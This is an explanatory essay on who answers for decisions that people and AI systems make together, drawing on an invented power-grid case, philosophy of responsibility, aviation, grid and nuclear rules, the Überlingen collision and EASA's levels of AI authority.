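# Who is responsible when people and AI systems decide together

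## What does it mean to be responsible for a shared decision?

When a person or an organisation is responsible for something, it can mean that they have a duty to make it go well, that they have an obligation to anyone it hurts, or that they are to blame afterwards. Aviation, electricity supply and nuclear power have long had rules that name the person who answers for each decision. Computers now make some of those decisions and share in others. *Machine intelligence* is a computer system that selects or carries out decisions itself. *Hybrid intelligence* is people and AI systems making decisions together, so that neither alone accounts for the result. Few rules settle who answers for either kind of decision, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "responsible".

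Suppose an operator is working alone on a winter night in the control room of a regional high-voltage grid. A storm has knocked out one line, shifting its load to a neighbouring one. An AI assistant calculates that the second line will overheat within minutes and recommends cutting power to a district of 30,000 homes. The operator reads the recommendation, sees nothing on the screen that contradicts it, and accepts it.

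The recommendation was wrong because the line could have carried the load until morning. The company had fitted a heavier cable to it in the autumn, but nobody had entered the new limit in the database that feeds the assistant. The software firm that built the assistant had not included a check for out-of-date limits, and the manager who put it into service knew the database ran weeks behind. A resident who depended on an electric breathing machine ended up in hospital.

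The case is invented, but only a little ahead of practice. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to advise operators in a real grid control room. It proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines up to a day ahead. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, foresees real-time recommendations in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to support operators in real time. The closest match to the case is the assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), which produces recommendations in under three seconds and applies the one the operator confirms. Its designers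 left the final decision to the operator "to preserve human control and accountability". Much of the dispute is about whether that is enough to preserve either.

### Who was responsible for the power cut?

That depends on the kind of responsibility.

*Role responsibility* is the set of duties that come with a position, fixed before anything happens. The operator had to keep the lines within their limits and cut off customers only when necessary. Someone else had to keep the database current.

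*Causal responsibility* is how much someone or something contributed to the outcome. Everyone in the story has some of it, and so do the AI assistant and the storm.

*Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame. The manager is a better candidate here than the operator, for reasons of control and knowledge discussed below.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The grid company may be liable even if its directors did nothing wrong, because employers commonly pay for the negligence of their staff.

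*Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The company's executives owe the regulator that explanation, but they may not have one to give. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports an expert's view that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why, though this is one person's impression and not a survey result. A company in that position can still be fully accountable, even though it cannot explain what its AI system did.

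### Actor, sense, occurrence

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues separate these meanings by asking the speaker to fill in each part of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution. "Is responsible for" can refer to causal, role, liability or moral responsibility, four senses they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. (They use "accountability" to mean deserving blame, a narrower idea than the duty to explain.) The occurrence can be any of seven kinds: a decision, an action or an omission by a person or institution, the same three by an AI system, or a consequence such as an injury.

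An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks. On this account, it cannot have legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act differently. Philosophers give other reasons for denying that it is morally responsible, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding, and one can reject any single reason and still accept the conclusion. In practice, this means an inquiry cannot end with the finding that the model got it wrong.

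Suppose that, the morning after the outage, the operator's union denies that the operator was responsible and the software firm insists that the operator was. They may both be right, because the union may mean that the operator is not *morally* responsible for the *outage*, while the firm may mean that the operator was *role*-responsible for the *decision to accept*. The company's lawyer, who says that the company is responsible, is talking about liability for the hospital stay. If they still disagree after each has specified the kind of responsibility they mean and what it is for, the disagreement is real.

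Whether someone is responsible can depend as much on which occurrence is in question as on which sense of responsibility is meant. Porter and colleagues describe a fictional collision between a crewless cargo ship and a crewed vessel. A remote operator on shore sees the danger, but the link to the ship fails before they can send a command, and the ship switches to autonomous mode. Its cameras are caked in salt after poor maintenance, its software fails to classify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator is not morally responsible for failing to steer the ship, because steering was impossible, but may well be to blame for failing to raise an alarm if that was possible.

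One test for causation, taken from legal theory, counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the power cut, the set contains the stale limit, the missing software check, the recommendation, the operator's acceptance and working switchgear. If any one were missing, the others would not have produced the outage, so each is a cause. The test also works when two operators each press a button and either press is enough to cause the outage. Both presses count as causes because each completes a sufficient set, whereas a simpler test that asks whether the outage would have happened anyway would count neither. The legal test gives only a yes or no answer, so some researchers use entropy measures from information theory to assess how much each party contributed.

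Porter and colleagues argue that causation is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility but sufficient for neither. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, causation is one of four elements of a negligence claim: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Many investigators avoid the word "cause" for fear of seeming to accuse someone, and a 2022 document from NHS England, the English health service, advised them to drop it. That fear looks excessive, because someone can cause harm without being to blame for it. The claim about liability needs some care, though, because an employer may have to pay for harm that an employee negligently caused.

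### Advice, approval, supervision, delegation

Responsibility for a shared decision depends partly on how the person and the machine divide the work. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sets out modes of human oversight for critical infrastructure, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe forms of joint work in control rooms. Together they give a scale with four main steps.

| Form | What the person does | Example in a power grid | If the person does nothing |
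|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Weighs information or options, then acts | Choosing among plans to relieve an overloaded line | The machine takes no action |
| Approval ("in the loop") | Accepts or rejects a proposed action | Restoring supply after a failure | The action does not happen |
| Supervision ("on the loop") | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Steady running, predictive maintenance | The action goes ahead |
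| Full delegation ("out of the loop") | Sets limits beforehand | Balancing load within milliseconds | The action goes ahead |

Sharma and Pursiainen draw the crucial line between approval and supervision, because approval makes the person part of the decision. The last column shows how each arrangement affects blame. A person who approves a decision contributes to a bad outcome by acting, while a supervisor contributes by failing to act, and the argument is then about whether the supervisor had time to notice and intervene. Under full delegation, nobody on shift contributes anything, and any human responsibility lies with whoever built the system, set its limits and switched it on.

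In the example, the assistant offered the night operator one plan to approve or reject. GridOptions instead advises operators by giving them several plans, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. An operator who compares plans has at least some basis for disagreeing.

Two other arrangements fit the scale less well. Sharma and Pursiainen add a "human in command", who sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds at which the machine must escalate a problem. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe full joint decision-making, in which the person and the AI both observe, decide and act in parallel. This works only if each can tell what the other is doing, and when.

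Real systems also switch between forms, or run several at once. Sharma and Pursiainen would reserve high-consequence decisions for human approval, but they also accept full automation where people are physically too slow to stop cascading failures. An overloaded line with minutes to spare falls between these cases. If the assistant could act alone with less than two minutes left but needed approval otherwise, the operator's responsibility would depend on the time left, and the operator would need to know which rule applied.

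### Control and knowledge

Besides causation, moral responsibility has two classical conditions. The person must have had *control*, meaning they could in practice have done otherwise, and *knowledge* of what they were doing.

Accounts differ on how much a person must know to be responsible. *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, by Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, gives the common formula: the person caused the outcome, knew what it would entail and could reasonably have acted otherwise. Porter and colleagues ask whether the person could reasonably have *foreseen* the consequences. The operator knew that homes would lose power but didn't know that the cut was needless, which is what calls for blame. If blame requires actual knowledge, the operator is blameless. If it requires only that a careful person would have found out, the answer depends on whether the operator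 could have done so from a second display, a call to the maintenance desk, or the history of wrong limits that everyone on the night shift joked about.

The control condition concerns what a person could practically choose. The screen had a button for rejecting the advice, but the operator had only a few minutes to decide and worked for a company that disciplines operators who let lines overheat, so rejecting it may not have been a practical option.

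People can be to blame for harm even if they had no control at the crucial moment. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, give the example of a drunk driver who can no longer see or steer well enough to avoid a crash. The driver is still to blame because they chose to drink knowing they would have to drive later. The same reasoning links the night shift to the manager's decision in the autumn, made under no time pressure, to put the assistant into service with a database known to be out of date. The manager could have waited, and could have foreseen trouble, though only of a general kind. This makes the argument weaker, because people who run large systems accept general risks every week, and most of them never hurt anyone.

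### The problem of many hands

Each step back in time also brings in more people. Somebody at the grid company forgot a database entry, somebody at the software firm decided that checking the limits was the customer's job, and somebody in purchasing never asked. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people influence a result that it is extremely hard to trace it fairly to any one of them. The problem is older than AI, but a learning system adds to it because its developers do not fully specify its outputs and so cannot foresee them all.

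According to Lyreskog and colleagues, most theories of collective responsibility require members to know that they belong to the collective, identify with it, intend the outcome together, and all contribute to it. The night operator and the firm's engineers have never met and intended no joint outcome, and the AI system among them has no intentions of the relevant kind. They therefore don't count as a collective under these theories, and none of them did enough to be responsible individually. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which someone should answer, though nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

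Lyreskog and colleagues respond by shifting attention to forward-looking duties, meaning who owes it to whom to keep the system working well and to improve it. That is sensible advice for the grid company, but it offers less to the resident in hospital, who wants to know who is responsible for what happened last night. Porter and colleagues keep the backward-looking question and insist that liability and moral responsibility must trace back to people and institutions somewhere in the system's life. Their framework makes this easier in one respect because it counts institutions as actors, so when nobody can tell which employee made a decision, the company can be held responsible in the first instance. But they also hold that the company's moral responsibility ultimately reduces to that of its members, so this mostly postpones the harder problem of identifying which members are responsible.

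### Ability, authority, responsibility

Flemisch and colleagues approach the matter as engineers and propose a rule for dividing responsibility before anything goes wrong. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply it to AI. A party's ability to control a situation should be at least as great as its authority, and its authority at least as great as its responsibility:

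responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

*Authority* is the recognised right to make or stop a decision. *Ability* covers skill and resources, including time, tools and information. A car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces even a skilled driver's ability. The rule closely restates the two classical conditions, knowledge and control. Flemisch and colleagues link ability to the knowledge condition and autonomy, meaning enough freedom from other influences on the situation, to the control condition.

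The night operator had complete authority over the power cut but little ability to judge it, so only the first half of the rule was met. This is the problem with only giving a human the final say. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that final authority without proper ability is not enough, and give the example of a manager who signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations without really taking part in the assessment. Law can make the same mistake. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times, which establishes the driver's authority but doesn't improve their reaction time.

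The company could fix the mismatch in two ways. It could raise the operator's ability, by showing the age of each line limit next to the recommendation or by adding a second person to the night desk. Or it could lower the operator's authority and responsibility together, for instance by requiring a supervisor's agreement before anyone cuts off a whole district. Porter and colleagues set similar requirements for role responsibility. A duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not clash with the person's other duties. "Check every recommendation thoroughly" and "act within three minutes" are each reasonable instructions, but the operator may have been unable to follow both.

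The rule can be hard to apply. Ability, authority and responsibility have no common unit, so whether one is "at least as great as" another is a matter of judgement in all but flagrant cases. The rule also limits how much responsibility each party can bear without specifying who bears the rest. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something that only humans can hold, so none of the operator's excess can pass to the AI assistant. It has to go to the manager, the software firm or someone else who could have prevented the error. The researchers want companies to log the human decisions behind a system's design and use, so that an investigator can trace any outcome to the people who shaped it. In the grid company's case, the log would show who approved the assistant in the autumn and what they knew about the database at the time.

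## How do aviation, power grids and nuclear plants assign responsibility to people?

A log of who approved what helps investigators after something goes wrong. Airlines, grid companies and nuclear plants also assign much of the responsibility in advance, by naming the person who answers for each decision and testing whether that person is competent to make it. Many of their rules followed accidents. The American rules are among the most detailed, and other countries have broadly similar ones, especially in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards.

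### The pilot in command

The main US rule for pilots, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" on it. In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may break any of the flight rules in the same part of the code without asking permission, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must then explain the deviation in a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asks for one.

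It can be unclear who the pilot in command is. Airlines must designate one for every flight, but private pilots often don't. *The Pilot in Command and the FARS* (Speciale and Venhuizen, 2007) describes the disputes that follow. Many of them reach the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties. On a training flight, the Board treats the instructor as the pilot in command, no matter who is holding the controls or how skilled the student is. When two instructors flew together and one declared herself in command, the Board treated her as the pilot in command. On a flying test, the examiner is not in command unless the examiner has agreed to be.

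A person in charge is not answerable for everything. In one case, an experienced pilot asked an instructor to come along while he or she tried out an unfamiliar type of aircraft. After touching down, the pilot applied full power to take off again, then cut the power without warning and braked hard with 300 feet of runway left. The aircraft went through a fence into a cornfield. The Board found that the instructor had been acting as an instructor but refused to impose strict liability (liability regardless of fault).

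The Board dealt more harshly with an instructor who had been drinking and who pulled back on the controls just before the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. It took the pull as evidence that the instructor was helping to manage the flight. One member agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning, because trying to soften a crash should hardly count as an offence. That member thought the instructor was at fault for getting into a position where they might need to take the controls while drunk. As in the argument about the drunk driver, this places the blame on an earlier choice.

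In a third case, a company owner named Thomas was helping an employee fly a twin-engined aircraft that needed only one pilot, working the radios and calling out checklists. The wheels failed to come down. As the employee levelled off to land, Thomas noticed that the indicator lights were dark and raised the alarm. The employee broke off the landing, but the propeller and antennas struck the runway as the aircraft pulled away. The Board suspended Thomas's licence for fifteen days, stressing that it was punishing Thomas's own conduct and not treating Thomas as the pilot in command. This is an awkward precedent, because Thomas was the one who spotted the problem. Speciale and Venhuizen call the decision "problematic at best" and point out that it could make second pilots hesitate to help.

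Pilots in command also have a defence of *reasonable reliance*, which the Board set out in *Administrator v. Fay and Takacs* (1992). It succeeds if the task belonged to someone else, the captain had no independent duty or ability to check it, and the captain had no reason to doubt that it had been done properly. These requirements are legal versions of the control and knowledge conditions. But the duty to check can come from an airline's manual, so an airline can remove the defence by adding a check to its manual, even if its crews don't have time to carry it out.

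### Giving orders on the grid

An aircraft has one crew, but a power grid runs through the territory of dozens of companies, and each company's equipment affects the others'. Grid rules therefore deal more with who can give orders to whom. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Compliance was voluntary until Congress changed the law in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

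In these standards, a "Transmission Operator" is a company, and the person at the desk is a "System Operator". Most duties fall on the company, but NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires companies to staff each real-time control post with a certified operator, who has shown competence in subjects such as voltage control and emergency operations. Someone without a certificate can do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same post, and a footnote gives the certified operator "ultimate responsibility" for how it is done. The company must also keep schedules or logs showing who worked at which post.

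NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires each transmission company to keep its area reliable by acting itself or giving orders to power stations and local distributors. Recipients must obey unless the order is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A company that can't comply must tell whoever gave the order. If it refuses because of a conflicting requirement, it must be able to produce the text of that requirement. It can't refuse just because it believes the order is a mistake. This limits arguments when time is short, but it leaves much of the responsibility with the person who gives the order.

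Reliability coordinators rank above the transmission companies and watch over larger areas. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2015) gives coordinators the same power over transmission companies, with the same exceptions. Orders had previously been binding mainly in emergencies. FERC wanted them to bind at all times, because a decision to switch a line, or to leave it alone, can also matter outside emergencies.

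FERC (2015) approved a definition of an order as a command from real-time operating staff to change or preserve the state of some part of the grid. A discussion of options doesn't count, so advice creates no duty to obey. Under NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (2017), the person receiving a spoken order repeats it, not necessarily word for word, and the person who gave it confirms the repetition or issues the order again. The *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2014) linked this to the official report on the 2003 blackout, which had recommended tighter communication, especially in emergencies.

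The rules on skipping the repetition are stricter in an emergency. In normal operation, the company has to assess its staff's habits at least once a year and correct them where necessary. In an emergency, a single omission is a violation, ranked as moderate if nothing further happens and as severe if instability or cascading failures result. Two operators can therefore make the same slip and expose their companies to quite different penalties. Philosophers call this *moral luck*. Setting penalties by outcome makes some sense, but the size of the penalty is a poor guide to how careful either operator was.

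Two other requirements in NERC's transmission standard bear on the winter-night power cut. Companies must give operators authority over planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring and control equipment. The 2003 blackout showed why operators need to know the state of these tools, because those in an Ohio control room didn't realise for more than an hour that their alarm software had stopped working. Companies must also use the most restrictive limit where limits differ. An operator who had seen both the old and the new limit for the reinforced line would probably have had to respect the old one until someone settled which was right. This rule protects against cascading failure, but on that night it would have supported the needless cut.

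### A licence for each reactor operator

Nuclear rules tie responsibility most closely to the individual. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plant and, separately, the people who run it. Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, as it stood in 2009, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may handle a plant's controls. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, with a senior operator in the control room. Other equipment that could affect the reactor's power may be operated only with the "knowledge and consent" of the operator at the controls. While fuel is being loaded, the senior operator supervising the work may have no other duties.

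Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses*, operators count as active only if they hold a post on the shift crew that requires a licence, carry out its duties and are responsible for them. This is almost exactly what philosophers call role responsibility, with an added test of whether the person can fulfil it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses*, a licence covers one plant and particular controls, and ends after six years or when the operator leaves the job. Operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning, including a full tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over a shift. Operators take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. The plant keeps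 the test papers and the operator's answers until the licence is due for renewal.

Like pilots, nuclear plant staff can depart from the plant's licence in an emergency, if the public needs immediate protection and they can see no permitted action that would provide it. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, "as a minimum". The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) proposed to clarify that phrase. Under its reading, the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and they need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. The decision can therefore pass during an emergency from someone the regulator has tested every year to someone it has never tested as an operator, though a site director may well have a wider view than the control room. The rest of the rules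 are meant to close this kind of gap between authority and ability.

Separately, NRC rules require the company to take reasonable steps to insure each site for $1.06 billion, or for as much as private insurers generally offer if that is less. Insurance payouts go first to stabilising the reactor and then to cleaning up. The NRC can also suspend or revoke the plant's licence.

A newer, optional set of rules ties responsibility less closely to individuals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* lets a plant adjust its output to follow demand if a licensed operator or an automated control or protection system can immediately refuse unsafe requests. The plant's license holder is still responsible for the result, whichever one it relies on.

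### The parts of a working system

The three industries differ in how much they leave to the individual, but their rules have eight parts in common.

| Part | An example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A named role | An airline designates a pilot in command before the flight | Each person assuming that the other is in charge |
| Proof of competence | Reactor operators take an operating test every year | Someone holding a post they can't fill |
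| Matching authority | A pilot may break flight rules in an emergency | Someone answering for a decision they weren't free to make |
| A duty to obey, with grounds for refusal | Power stations follow grid orders unless they are impossible, unsafe or unlawful | Long arguments in an emergency, and obedience to dangerous orders |
| Handover | Two pilots say aloud which of them has the controls | A moment when nobody is in control, or both are |
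| Records | Grid companies keep voice recordings for at least 90 days | Disputes that rest on memory and self-interest |
| Independent investigation | The NTSB, not the airline, investigates a crash | An organisation explaining away its own mistakes |
| Sanctions on person and organisation | An operator can lose a licence and a company can pay a fine | Either one shifting the whole cost to the other |

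The parts depend on one another. Without a handover rule, naming a role establishes little more than who was in charge at the start of a shift. Recording an order is of little use if nobody independent listens to the recording, and a duty to obey is dangerous if the person giving orders has never had to prove they can do the job.

The three industries differ most in how independent their investigations are. Under ICAO's standards, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law also keeps NTSB accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to withhold information. In nuclear power, the regulator that licensed a plant usually also investigates it. NERC writes the grid standards, helps to enforce them and investigates blackouts, although the largest blackouts usually lead to a joint inquiry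 with the government.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

These arrangements took shape when orders came from people. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people, many of them children, and the other was a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was responsible for both.

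One controller was working two screens while a colleague rested, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the radar system had left it without its usual visual warning of converging aircraft. They had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup was faulty, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through. A late flight into a nearby airport was taking up much of the controller's attention.

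Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. It first warns the crew that another aircraft is close. If the danger persists, the units on the two aircraft coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
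| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of this, told the Tupolev again to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller didn't take it in |
| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster |
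| 0 | The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's co-pilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's screen did not show that TCAS had issued any instructions.

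The Tupolev's crew had a duty to obey both air traffic control and TCAS, but had no clear rule for which to put first. Their flight manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, while other guidance prohibited manoeuvring against it. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the crew had followed the controller against TCAS and that the controller had noticed the conflict too late. It also named the contradictory rules and Skyguide's management as causes.

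Since November 2003, ICAO has required pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's order. Pilots may decline if following it would endanger the aircraft, but they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path, and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. This lasts until the danger has passed and the controller is back in charge. Everyone involved can therefore know in advance when responsibility will shift and when it will return.

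This gave TCAS's instructions priority over a human controller's for a few seconds, on one narrow question, but responsibility for the flight stays with the pilot. The step was smaller than it may look, because the designers could specify what the equipment should do in each kind of encounter, and pilots could practise the response in a simulator. Engineers later improved TCAS's ability to reverse an instruction when one of the aircraft isn't following it, and European airliners had to have the new version by the end of 2015.

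Whether this shows a mature system is debatable. US law required large airliners to carry TCAS by the end of 1993, but for about a decade it remained partly unclear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided in much the same way, when one captain followed a controller's order to descend against a TCAS instruction to climb, yet the rule changed only after Überlingen. Even with a clear rule, European monitoring has since found that some crews respond too weakly to TCAS instructions and some still climb or descend in the wrong direction.

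### Blame and just culture

Naming one responsible person in advance also gives everyone an obvious person to blame. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died at Überlingen killed the controller. Courts have sometimes blamed front-line staff too. After two airliners collided near Zagreb in 1976, killing 176 people, a Yugoslav court tried eight people from air traffic control and imprisoned only one, a controller. A failed handover had left that controller handling a crowded sector alone while a colleague looked for a relief who was late for the shift.

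The Überlingen prosecutions went further up the organisation. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences. The verdicts matched the investigators' findings better, but they came five years after the collision, by which time the controller had died.

The industry's answer is known as *just culture*. Staff are punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations, but not for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience. European Union law has defined the term along these lines since 2014. The reason for the approach is mainly practical: people who expect punishment hide their errors, and an organisation can't fix problems that go unreported. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommends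 a substitution test of whether another person with the same training might have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, replacing the person won't remove the danger.

Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty for a violation if it was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was reported to NASA within ten days. In 2001, Denmark passed a law protecting air traffic controllers who report their mistakes, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900.

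In *Just Culture* (2007), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, points out that the main difficulty is deciding where honest error ends and gross negligence begins, because the answer depends heavily on who decides. A manager may call an operator reckless for conduct that colleagues consider normal on a night shift. In most countries, prosecutors can also bring charges regardless of a company's policy.

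Bereaved families can also reasonably object that a report promising improvements doesn't tell them who wronged them. Just culture deals with punishing front-line staff, and it need not protect the organisation from liability or its managers from scrutiny. In practice, though, a company can blame "the system" to avoid naming anyone. The substitution test would probably clear the operator in the winter power cut. It would be less likely to clear the manager who had months to think about a database known to be out of date, unless most managers in the industry would have done the same. The test can therefore excuse a careless decision when the whole profession is careless.

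### Evidence that the rules work

The worldwide risk of death in airline travel fell about fortyfold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety* (2024). Rules about responsibility don't account for all of that improvement, because the same decades brought more reliable engines, better weather forecasts, realistic simulators and the collision-avoidance system TCAS. No country runs airliners without a pilot in command, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much the rules contributed.

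The evidence is somewhat better for single parts. In studies of recorded American air traffic conversations in the 1990s, Kim Cardosi found that pilots repeated fewer than one message in a hundred incorrectly, and that controllers caught many of those errors but far from all. Repetition therefore catches mistakes, but the studies don't show how many accidents it prevents. The Danish figures show that protecting people from punishment brings in reports. More reports should help an organisation find hazards, but they don't prove that there are fewer collisions.

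Formal safeguards such as licensing can be in place and still fail. The operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979, were licensed, but the exams they had passed tested the wrong skills. A control-room light led them to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. A presidential commission found serious faults in their training, the control room's design, the companies involved and the regulator. Later rules put more emphasis on simulators and on practising breakdowns, and required more licensed staff on each shift.

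Mandatory grid standards haven't ended large blackouts either. In September 2011, a failure that began in Arizona cut off power to about 2.7 million customers there, in southern California and in Mexico. FERC and NERC found that companies had planned poorly and hadn't known enough about conditions on neighbouring networks. One utility later agreed to a $12 million penalty. The standards gave investigators a useful, definite benchmark for judging the companies, but they hadn't made the companies pay enough attention to the networks around them.

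Much of the evidence for the eight parts comes from accidents in which one was missing or didn't work. This evidence is persuasive about how a particular disaster happened but weaker about how much each part helps, because hardly anyone investigates cases where two people misunderstood an order and no harm resulted.

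## Which parts are missing when a machine decides or shares the decision?

AI systems take on broader tasks than TCAS, and their designers can't list every output in advance, so it's unclear how many of the eight parts exist when an AI system makes or shares a decision.

Existing rules often apply to AI without mentioning it. A pilot in command, for example, is responsible for a flight whether bad advice came from a colleague, a paper chart or a neural network. Counting only the rules that mention AI would therefore overstate the gap, while counting every rule that names a responsible person would understate it. A more useful test is whether the rules cover the machine's share of a decision as well as the human's, by specifying who tests the machine, who can overrule it and who is responsible for its mistakes.

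### From full authority to none

Aviation regulators have done the most work on this, especially the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's technical rules for flying. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA sorted AI systems into levels by how much authority they leave to the "end user", such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of aviation regulators adds a Level 0.

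| Level | What the AI system does | What the user can do | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with it | Not graded |
| 1A | Improves the information the user sees | Decides and acts | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Decides and acts | Full |
| 2A | Acts under the user's direction, for example by continuing an automatic landing | Can check every decision and stop every action | Full |
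| 2B | Takes some decisions itself, towards a shared goal | Can step in on every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing, because no user is involved | None |

EASA's level for an AI system is a fixed label for the most the system can do, and EASA uses it to decide how much evidence the manufacturer must supply. It doesn't show who is doing what at a given moment. At Level 2B, the crew and the AI system can redistribute tasks during the flight, so an investigator who knows only the level can't tell which of them was managing the speed when something went wrong. EASA does set one useful limit, which is that a task can never belong to both the user and the AI system at once.

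EASA holds that the user "consistently remains accountable" at Level 2, and it regards accountability arrangements at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. A Level 2B pilot therefore has only partial authority but remains fully accountable, which seems to break the principle that responsibility should not exceed authority.

In EASA's example, the AI system manages the speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it flies) and trim, and does not interfere with the throttles. EASA writes that the AI system "takes responsibility for the speed", but this can only mean that the system has the task, because the pilot still has to answer for the result.

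EASA could reply that the pilot can step in at any time, and so keeps full authority even while using only part of it. That is reasonable if the pilot is likely to notice a problem in time, but less so if people tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it (automation bias).

### Two drafts and an open question

EASA followed the concept paper with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone pilots, it also leaves out systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning while in use.

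Within those limits, the specifications would supply several of the missing parts. EASA told Halldale, the trade publisher of *Navigating the Runway*, that organisations would have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records for investigators. The 2024 concept paper already calls for manufacturers to list each user's role, responsibilities and expected training, and to describe who does what when the AI system isn't working properly.

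None of this is binding yet. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would write the general specifications into the rules for each branch of aviation. The first proposal also leaves out the hardest question about responsibility, because it covers only the levels where EASA thinks the answer hasn't changed.

EASA expects the answer to change at Level 3. Its 2024 paper acknowledged that giving an AI system full authority would affect accountability, but left the matter for later guidance. EASA published a draft of that guidance on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. In it, EASA (2026) explores operations in which the user is remote or absent.

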